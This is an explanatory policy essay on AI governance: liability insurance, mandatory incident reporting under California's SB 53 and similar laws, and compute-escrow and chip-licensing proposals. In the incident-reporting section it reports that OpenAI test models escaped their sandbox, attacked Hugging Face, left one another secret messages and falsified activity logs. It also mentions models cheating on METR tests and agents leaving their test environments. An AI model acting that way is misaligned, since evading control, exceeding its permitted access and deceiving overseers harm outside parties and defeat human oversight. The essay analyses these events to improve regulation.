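The main reply is that insurance works worst for the largest disasters. Insurers set prices from past losses, and there are no past AI catastrophes. They also cap payouts. Suppose a policy pays at most $2 billion. One precaution would prevent a $1 billion accident, and another would prevent an equally likely $100 billion accident. The second prevents a hundred times as much harm but saves the insurer only twice as much. Insurers would therefore push developers hardest to prevent frequent, moderate accidents, where customers already apply some pressure.

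Weil proposes letting courts award extra damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse. A developer whose model caused $10 million of harm while evading its operators' control might pay many times that amount, to reflect the disaster it risked. This would give developers and insurers a reason to care about risks too large to insure. But it works only if a smaller accident happens first and courts can estimate how close it came to disaster.

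The two proposals could also support each other. An insurer would need someone to assess the models it covered, and unlike the developer, it would want the assessment to be accurate. If a state made insurance compulsory, insurers could become the customers that California's IVOs don't yet have.

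## Mandatory incident reporting: laws that missed the first major incident

Incident reporting requires little of a developer compared with writing proofs, training models by debate or admitting an outside auditor, which may be why legislatures have gone further with it. California's SB 53 has required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents since January 1, 2026. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company, but state officials concluded that the law had not required a report.

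### Why companies report too little

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its test environment that could let a model reach the internet, and four competitors have the same flaw without knowing it. Each competitor faces a 10% chance of an accident that would cost it $50 million, so a warning is worth $5 million to each of them, or $20 million in total. Warning them would cost the first developer $8 million in legal fees, lost contracts and bad publicity, and it would gain nothing because it has already fixed its own flaw.

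All five developers would still gain from a rule that made everyone report. Each report would cost the developer filing it $8 million and save the others a combined $20 million. If such flaws turned up equally often at all five, each developer would gain an average of $2.4 million per report. But each would do even better by reading its rivals' reports and never filing its own. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so developers will report too few flaws if reporting is voluntary.

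Governments can fine companies that fail to report incidents, but hidden incidents are hard to find. If officials discovered one in ten, the fine would have to exceed $80 million for reporting to be cheaper than hiding. Governments can also make reporting less damaging to companies by keeping reports confidential or promising not to punish companies for what they disclose.

Incident reports also help governments write better rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Officials may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. *Trust but Verify* presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence about the risks.

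### What pilots and hospitals report

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but nobody had warned TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots distrusted it because the FAA could fine them or suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA began receiving the reports instead, and the programme was named the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA has extensive expertise in aviation but no power to punish pilots, and its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing a report.

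Pilots who report within ten days also get limited immunity. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if the violation was unintentional, involved no crime or accident, and was the pilot's first in five years. The system has collected more than two million reports, although no law requires pilots to file them.

Hospitals show that reporting can fail even when staff aren't trying to hide anything. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department published a study of patients in Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The hospitals had reporting systems, but staff had not reported 86% of the events in which care harmed a patient. Staff hadn't thought of 62% of all the events as something they were supposed to report. Another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but hadn't this time. (The figures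 add up to 87% because of rounding.) Staff reported 40 of the 293 harmful events in the sample, and hospitals changed a policy or practice after five.

A reporting system needs a definition of an incident that people can apply when one happens, and someone who acts on the reports. Immunity and anonymity helped in aviation, but anonymity would be harder to provide in AI. Removing a pilot's name works because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a competitor who read about an incident with an unusual new model could probably guess whose it was.

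Before any reporting laws existed, volunteers and international bodies tried to collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database has catalogued more than a thousand since 2020, and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a similar monitor. Both rely mainly on news coverage, which works for voice-cloning fraud and self-driving car crashes because they have victims and witnesses. But an incident inside a developer's own test systems won't reach the news unless the developer or an employee discloses it.

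### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt at a reporting law for frontier AI was part of SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut down a dangerous model. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General. Such incidents included a critical failure of the developer's controls and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The event had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, but it did not have to hurt anyone.

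Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest models and wasn't based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems could do. He then appointed a group of experts, who recommended in a June 2025 report that developers be required to report incidents and users be allowed to report them. Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out some of the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025.

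*California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. All of these developers must report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue have further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and regularly sending the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

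A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report need only include the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

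The law exempts these reports from public records requests. Starting January 1, 2027, the emergency office must give the Legislature and the governor a yearly summary that doesn't identify the companies. The July 2025 version of the bill would have sent reports to the Attorney General, who also enforces the law. Sending them to the emergency office is slightly closer to the aviation model. But the Attorney General can also pass them on to other officials, and developers get no immunity for what they disclose.

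The law also does not create a channel for warning other developers. State officials may share a report with the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. In the example of the shared flaw, the entire benefit came from competitors learning about it, and an anonymized annual summary would probably reach them too late.

The Legislature greatly narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident over the summer of 2025. The earlier wording comes from *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing.

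| Type of incident | Bill in July 2025 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights | always | only if it results in death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk comes true | more than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage | more than 50 people, or over $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model | if it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property | only if it causes death or injury |
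| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | unless a test was designed to elicit this | same exception, and the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The threshold for a catastrophe became somewhat easier to meet, but the thresholds for the other three categories became harder to meet. According to the committee's September analysis, the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. If officials discovered one hidden incident in ten, the expected fine for hiding an incident would be at most $100,000, which would give the company a financial reason to report only incidents that cost less than that to disclose.

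### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. The legislature had passed a broader definition of a reportable incident in June 2025, similar to the one in SB 1047, but the final law uses California's definition, so the shorter deadline doesn't apply to incidents that definition leaves out. Illinois copied the definition in SB 315, which also requires audits. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that all three states define a critical safety incident identically.

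The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. One requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not fine violators until a year later. The fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The other duty concerns "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. It was due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

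A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explains how developers can meet the first duty. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, including a cyberattack, even if no one is injured. This fits an AI system breaking into a company far better than anything in the American definition. It is less clear how the duty applies to an unreleased experimental model.

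### When OpenAI and the public found out

OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had confined them to a closed environment and turned off some of the safeguards that normally block such attacks. The models apparently broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. OpenAI (2026) described them as "hyperfocused" on solving it. Nobody seems to have told them to leave the test environment or attack a real company.

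On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems, but did not name the source. On July 21, OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

OpenAI has not said when it first knew. Its statement says its security team noticed the activity internally, and that Hugging Face had already begun to contain the attack when the two companies made contact. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test.

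If OpenAI made that connection on July 16 or later, the 15-day deadline would have fallen on July 31 at the earliest. OpenAI published its statement ten days before that date. It disclosed more than SB 53 would have required, and sooner, though it was under no clear obligation to do so. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly, and it is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have come forward otherwise.

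Earlier events make voluntary disclosure look less reliable. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. In September, Reuters linked the company to a May incident in which autonomous agents had taken over a German website. That incident had gone undisclosed for more than three months. A report in May or June might have prompted someone to ask harder questions before the agents reached Hugging Face.

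OpenAI also limited what outsiders could investigate. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards and response had worked. They could therefore say a good deal about the agents' behaviour, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped the agents earlier.

Even this limited openness was useful to a competitor. At a hearing recorded in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Kyla Guru of Anthropic said that the Hugging Face incident had led her company to review 141,000 of its own test logs. The company found three cases in which its models had entered real organizations' systems because someone had mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic stopped the testing and notified the organizations.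 Incident reporting is supposed to help companies in this way, but here the warning came from a public statement rather than a report to the state.

### Applying the definition

An incident meets SB 53's definition if it fits any one of four parts. The first covers theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), but only if someone is injured or killed as a result. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so it doesn't fit this part.

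The second part covers harm from a catastrophic risk. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. OpenAI's agents carried out a cyberattack and appear to have evaded control. But a single incident must also kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and the harm to Hugging Face was far less than that.

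The third part, loss of control, applies only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the July 2025 wording, financial or property damage would have been enough, so the break-in might well have qualified.

This leaves deception, which has three conditions. The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that public accounts didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. In late August, METR and Redwood found that the agents had left each other secret messages and falsified parts of their activity logs, so the first condition now looks satisfied.

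The deception must also have happened outside a test "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception is narrower than KQED's account, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment. As far as anyone outside the company knows, it didn't design the test to see whether models would deceive OpenAI or attack a real business. Arnold and Llerena also think this condition was arguably met.

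The last condition, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy, is that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes a catastrophe slightly more likely, and this incident was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But hundreds of agents had escaped their developer's control, falsified records and attacked a stranger without instructions. It is hard to imagine an incident that hurt nobody giving much clearer evidence of increased risk.

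The law does not define how large an increase must be to count as "material", so a developer has a respectable argument for reading the word narrowly. The state also took the narrow view when Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He said this before METR and Redwood had published their evidence of deception, which shows how much the decision can depend on facts that only come out in an investigation.

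Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The models had acted in ways no user requested, and OpenAI's controls had failed. But SB 1047 also required a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, so OpenAI could have made a similar argument. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have been harder to avoid, because loss of control that damaged property was enough by itself.

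### Why the definition became so narrow

The bill covered damage to property in July, but those words had been removed by September, so a simple drafting error can't explain the change to loss of control. The committee's September analysis lists the requirement of actual harm, the lower penalty and the removal of compulsory audits among several changes made "to address opposition concerns".

It is harder to establish who wanted this particular change. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* names OpenAI, the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet as opponents of the bill, while Anthropic supported it. The public objections were mostly about other matters. Fortune (2025) quoted an executive at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who warned that the law could squeeze out startups and lead to fifty different sets of state rules.

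The governor mattered at least as much as the lobbyists. At the September 2025 hearing, a representative of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, said the final amendments came from negotiations with Newsom's administration and other interested groups (transcript in CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and Wiener later told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a bill "that he would sign". An opponent who could persuade the governor's staff didn't need to persuade the Legislature, where the committee approved the narrowed bill 12 to 1.

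Fear of too many reports may also have played a part, since an office that received thousands of trivial reports could easily overlook an important one. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

The Legislature had good reason to add some kind of filter for deception. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, as Arnold and Llerena recall. Under the July wording, a developer might have had to report every case in which a model misled it during an ordinary test.

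There was much less reason to worry that reports of loss of control would overwhelm the agency receiving them. Anthropic found three break-ins in 141,000 test logs. By November, the governor's office was counting "dozens" of recent incidents in which AI models had left their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. A state agency can manage a few dozen reports a year, and these are the incidents it would most want to hear about.

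Negotiation with industry and the governor therefore best explains the injury requirement. The deception clause addressed a real problem, but badly, because it makes the duty to report depend on how much the incident reveals about catastrophic risk, and officials need the report to work that out. Arnold and Llerena criticize the whole definition on the same grounds.

California made incident reporting mandatory, but in a reduced form that excludes many of the near misses from which others could learn. The reduction came before the law had ever been used. The United crew that narrowly missed the mountain in 1974 would not have had to report anything under a rule that covers only incidents involving death or injury.

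### The response

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On August 21, 2026, it asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*. Under its proposal, developers would have to watch new models while training and testing them, and catch any that hacked into a computer system or got hold of confidential data. OpenAI also wanted tougher cybersecurity rules at every stage of development.

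OpenAI said its own new precautions had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", which gives it a reason to want its competitors to face the same costs and delays. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect established developers from newer ones but might also be necessary. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that large companies can absorb compliance costs that young ones often can't.

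The timing fits the demand explanation, because OpenAI changed its position only after an accident of the kind reporting is meant to address. The request also fits a coordination problem, since OpenAI wanted a rule that applied to everyone. Neither reading suggests that reports are too expensive. Monitoring and containing the models is the expensive part, and a developer that doesn't monitor its models may have nothing to report.

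In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order also convened a group of experts, including Gillian Hadfield, to recommend changes to state law and consider how a dangerous model could be shut down.

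The state published its recommendations on November 18. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the governor's office, they include:

- wider incident reporting
- safety standards set by the state, with independent testing during training, development and use
- verified procedures for shutting models down, and state power to order a shutdown in an emergency
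- power to limit "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input.

These are still proposals. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026) reports that his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

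Arnold and Llerena propose one form of wider reporting, which would require a report when an incident is likely to change what officials or the public believe about the risks. Such incidents include unexpected events, signs that a model has advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of the developer's security. Theft of a model or loss of control over one would count even if it did no harm. Because this standard is vague, they would let an agency set the details and revise them as it learned which reports were useful.

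They also want more detailed reports. SB 53 requires a short description, which would not have revealed how difficult it was for OpenAI's agents to escape, whether there had been earlier warnings, or how long the company took to notice. Officials often can't know what to ask until after an incident, so an agency would need the power to investigate. To limit the burden, a developer could send a simple notice at first and a full account once it had dealt with the emergency. Less urgent matters could go into regular reports.

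However, a wider duty to report whatever risk assessments uncover could encourage companies to avoid reports by looking less carefully, unless the law also specifies how thorough the assessments must be. Anthropic found its three cases only because it searched its logs. Arnold and Llerena propose setting minimum requirements for the assessments and allowing companies to submit some findings anonymously or in aggregate. Minimum requirements would make incident reporting depend on outside checks of the developer's work, which California has not yet made compulsory.

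No official count of the reports is public, so nobody outside the state government can say how well even the current law works. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The first yearly summary will cover only incidents that developers or the public reported and the emergency office reviewed. If there are none, legislators will not be able to tell whether developers had no serious incidents, had some that the law doesn't cover, or broke the law by failing to report.

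## Compute escrow: placing chips under someone else's control

"Compute escrow" refers to a family of ideas, with no single standard proposal. In escrow, a third party holds something valuable, such as the deposit on a house, until the buyer and seller have kept their promises. These proposals would do the same with AI chips, or with permission to run them. Whoever controls the chips could stop a dangerous training run before it finished, whereas an incident report reaches the authorities after something has gone wrong.

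The closest match in name is a short passage in *Demonstrating Restraint* by Patell and Guest (2026), who ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to house many American chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies would still use the chips remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if the US government broke its promise.

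Patell and Guest call the idea speculative and raise several problems. If the chips were due back on a fixed date, the United States could wait until then, so the chips might have to stay abroad indefinitely. Nobody knows how many chips would be enough, because a loss that would be serious today might be trivial to a country that AI had made far richer. A country aggressive enough to break its promise might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to attack its victim and the host at the same time.

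### Why theorists chose compute

AI developers need algorithms, data, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy an algorithm, and people can change employers, but a chip can be in only one place at a time. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* calls compute detectable because training an advanced system takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to buy or run unnoticed.

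Chips are also countable, and very few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. An authority could therefore track each new chip from a handful of factories to the buyer's data centre.

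These facts made it natural to base rules on a compute threshold, a number of operations above which a rule applies, such as the 10^26 in California's SB 53. Such rules assume that dangerous capabilities take a lot of compute, which seemed a safe assumption while developers kept using more of it. Lawfare reports that the compute used to train leading systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years.

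### Chips that need a licence

One design puts the lock inside the chip. A licensing scheme could work like this:

1. The manufacturer gives each chip its own identity and software that refuses to run without a valid licence.
2. A regulator issues a licence for a certain chip and a certain number of operations, and signs it with a secret digital key.
3. The chip checks the signature, which it can do without knowing the secret key, and counts the operations it performs.
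4. When the chip reaches the limit, it stops until it receives another licence.

Suppose 100,000 chips share a training run of 10^26 operations, so each must perform 10^21. If each licence covers 10^20 operations and a chip performs 4 × 10^14 per second, a licence lasts about three days. A regulator worried about the run could end it within about three days by declining to renew the licences, without sending anyone to the building.

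A plain licence treats all work alike, so a regulator who used it to stop a training run would also stop the chips from serving customers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes a more selective version, known as FlexHEG, which adds a second processor to the AI chip and seals both in a tamper-proof enclosure. The second processor can enforce rules on the AI chip, for example by requiring a licence only for computations above a certain size. Its software can be updated as the rules change.

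Whoever signs the licences and updates controls the chips. If one government signs them, it can switch off everyone else's chips, which other governments are unlikely to accept. Requiring signatures from several governments would solve this, but any one of them could then block a renewal. The conditions for release are just as unsettled. A regulator might renew a licence once a developer had passed certain safety tests, but somebody would have to choose the tests, which raises the same problems as regulatory markets.

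Delay is the main safety tax. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, a common standard of comparison, cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost about $3.1 billion. If they last four years, each idle day wastes about $2 million. If a regulator renewed a licence a month late, the developer would lose about $64 million.

Some of the technology already exists. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) points out that Apple uses hardware locks to keep unauthorised applications off iPhones, and that many video games rely on a security chip. But a government trying to break into an AI chip would have better laboratories than someone cheating at a game. In the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), FlexHEG's supporters hoped to demonstrate convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, June 2025) still put the main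 design two to five years away.

### Chips in declared sites

Another approach controls the buildings that house the chips and leaves the chips unmodified. The most complete treaty text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Governments that signed it would have 120 days to find every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and move it to a site declared to a new international agency. They would have to update their lists of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.

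The agency would watch the declared sites continuously, using inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Its powers over a training run would depend on the run's size:

| Operations in the training run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| under 10^22 | no approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | report it in advance, and the agency can pause it |
| over 10^24 | banned, unless the agency's council makes an exception |

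If the agency did not answer a report within 30 days, the developer could go ahead, though the agency could extend the deadline. If the agency could not tell what a group of chips was doing, their operator would have to switch them off.

A related plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025), would let companies keep their chips and use them for permitted work, such as running existing models. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100s could become monitored sites without moving their chips, while clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move to shared monitored sites.

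So the national government keeps physical custody of the chips, and the agency controls permission to use them. But the draft contains no condition that would eventually free the chips for larger training runs. An exception requires a two-thirds vote of a 15-member council and a finding by the agency's head that the activity is safe. This makes the plan closer to an indefinite ban than to an escrow that both sides expect to end.

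The If Anyone Builds It draft describes its numbers as guesses. It leaves the exact definition of an AI chip and many of the monitoring methods to annexes that nobody has written. It would have the agency develop better ways to see what chips are doing, but the agency doesn't exist either. Inspectors could start with simple methods such as switching chips off, since a chip without power can't train anything, but this is also the most expensive way to verify a promise.

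### A data centre that rivals check together

Rival states might accept less intrusive checks if each could verify the other's training runs without seeing its secrets. Scher and Thiergart consider a data centre that both sides trust. Each state would declare what its large data centres had done and save regular records of its models during training. The joint data centre would then rerun randomly chosen parts of the work to see whether the results matched.

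A small sample would be enough to catch a large lie. Suppose a state divides the record of a training run into 100,000 segments and falsifies 1% of them. If inspectors rerun 300 at random, the chance that they pick at least one false segment is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The inspectors would repeat only 0.3% of the work, so a joint site with a few hundred chips could check a site with 100,000. But rounding can make the same calculation give slightly different results on different chips, and the inspectors would need to distinguish these differences from cheating.

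Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how secure chips could confirm that a training run followed agreed rules without revealing its test results or how much compute it used. The joint site would report only whether the run passed. The state could keep using its chips after a pass, while a failure would presumably lead to an inspection or a dispute.

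*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) explains that secure boot can restrict a chip to approved software, but the company that made the hardware usually does the approving. China would be very unlikely to accept Nvidia in that role, and the United States would be very unlikely to accept Huawei. Both governments would have to approve the software, guard the building together and confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips before they arrived.

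Only small parts of this exist. Baker and colleagues cite a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used secure hardware to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools. The participants were cooperating, whereas the joint data centre has to work between governments that expect each other to cheat. Koopmanschap and Barten, who compared eight proposals for international agreements, describe the monitoring methods as unfinished and don't address how the United States and China would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. Rerunning the work a state declares also wouldn't detect chips it hasn't declared.

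### When the same capability needs fewer chips

Every design has to cope with falling compute requirements. Take a training run of 10^26 operations on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, which is about 40% of an H100's top speed. The run takes

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. After one year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability in about 5 days on the same chips, or in 29 days on about 17,000 of them.

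Sixfold is a high estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly two to six times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites work on image recognition in which the compute needed for a fixed score halved every nine months, or fell about 2.5 times a year. The difference matters a great deal after a few years:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time on 100,000 chips after one year | Chips for a 29-day run after two years | Years until 10,000 chips can do it in 29 days |
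|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 14 days | 25,000 | 3.3 |
| 3 times | 10 days | 11,000 | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 5 days | 2,800 | 1.3 |

Data centres become hard to find below roughly 10,000 H100s. A site with 10,000 draws about 10 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten explain that satellites can usually spot it because its cooling towers look out of place on such a small building. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten base the 10,000-chip figure on a single study. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a government trying to hide a site could also make it harder to find.

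Even without better algorithms, a government with ten thousand chips could complete the original run in about 290 days. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for.

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was already training models with less compute than outsiders had thought. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a 10^26 threshold could miss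 capable models (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June.

The disclosure started an argument within a day. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, called it "really bad news" for most agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" of the year's Claude models, so the strongest might have used more compute, and that what matters is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require. Both have a point. The disclosure shows that a regulator can't assume a large gap between the threshold and the frontier, though it doesn't show that anyone can build the most capable model with a few thousand chips.

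A modest secret project could probably benefit from most of the recent improvements in algorithms, although there is some evidence that small operators gain less from them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but at 10^16 operations the gain might have been only about 20-fold. Even 500 chips running for a year, however, perform about 6 × 10^24 operations, hundreds of millions of times as many.

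### Which designs survive

Cheaper training does the most damage to plans that rely on a fixed threshold or on finding hidden data centres, and less to control over individual chips. A licensed chip still needs its licence however efficient the algorithm is, and an inspector in a declared data centre can still switch it off. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that tracking new chips and monitoring known sites remain workable as the threshold falls, but finding hidden sites does not. Costs would rise, though, because a lower threshold means more owners have to be licensed or inspected.

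The exemption for small clusters is a weakness in the declared-sites plan. Sixteen H100s at 40% of their top speed would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, the limit in the If Anyone Builds It draft. If training became six times more efficient each year, the same chips could reach the same capability in about ten months after one year of progress, and in about 50 days after two. To address this, the draft lets the agency lower its limits and restricts research that would make training more efficient. The plan would therefore have to control ideas as well, even though it started with chips because they are easier to control.

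The joint data centre still works for training runs that states declare. Finding undeclared runs requires another mechanism, ideally a registry that tracks chips from the factory. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set one up in under a year. Better algorithms weaken Patell and Guest's version of escrow the most, since they let the United States do more with the chips it kept at home. Losing the chips abroad would still hurt, because they would be valuable for running models, but perhaps not enough to deter a government that already had the model it wanted.

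Regulators could measure something other than compute. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan welcomed the data but pointed out that this loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) describes three Claude Sonnet models that had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities, so a limit based on loss alone would have treated them the same.

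Total compute may be a better target than the size of one training run, because developers also use compute for the experiments that produce better algorithms. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log everything their chips do and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. Companies would then limit the share they spend on making AI more capable. In one illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and most of the freed compute goes to customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share at 15% starting in January 2027 would delay an explosive acceleration in AI progress by a year, though they aren't confident in the details.

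Their plan avoids much of the political difficulty of escrow by leaving the chips with the companies. But it also removes the outside control that was meant to make escrow work, so no outsider could stop a company that changed its mind. Apart from the pilot tests with secure hardware, this plan and all the designs above are still only proposals.

### What governments adopted instead

Governments control AI chips mostly to keep them from rivals. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and the US government has revised the rules several times since. Companies are legally required to follow these controls, and no form of mutual compute escrow has come close to that level of adoption.

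Chinese companies could still rent advanced chips in other countries. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department now has some of the power of an escrow agent, since it can withhold permission to supply computing power even when the chips never enter China. But permission depends on who the customer is, so an American developer can use the same chips without showing that its next model is safe.

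Smuggling is the other gap, and Congress has been considering location checks to close it. The simplest check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key that never leaves it. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres away, because no signal can travel farther than that and back in the time. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key. A server in Singapore could therefore confirm that a chip was not in Beijing.

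*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's CSET, describes such checks as a leading proposal for enforcing export controls. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require them or something similar for exported chips. According to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department could choose between several methods, including location signals and inspections, and would have up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without saying they must be unannounced, so a smuggler could move the evidence before the inspectors arrived.

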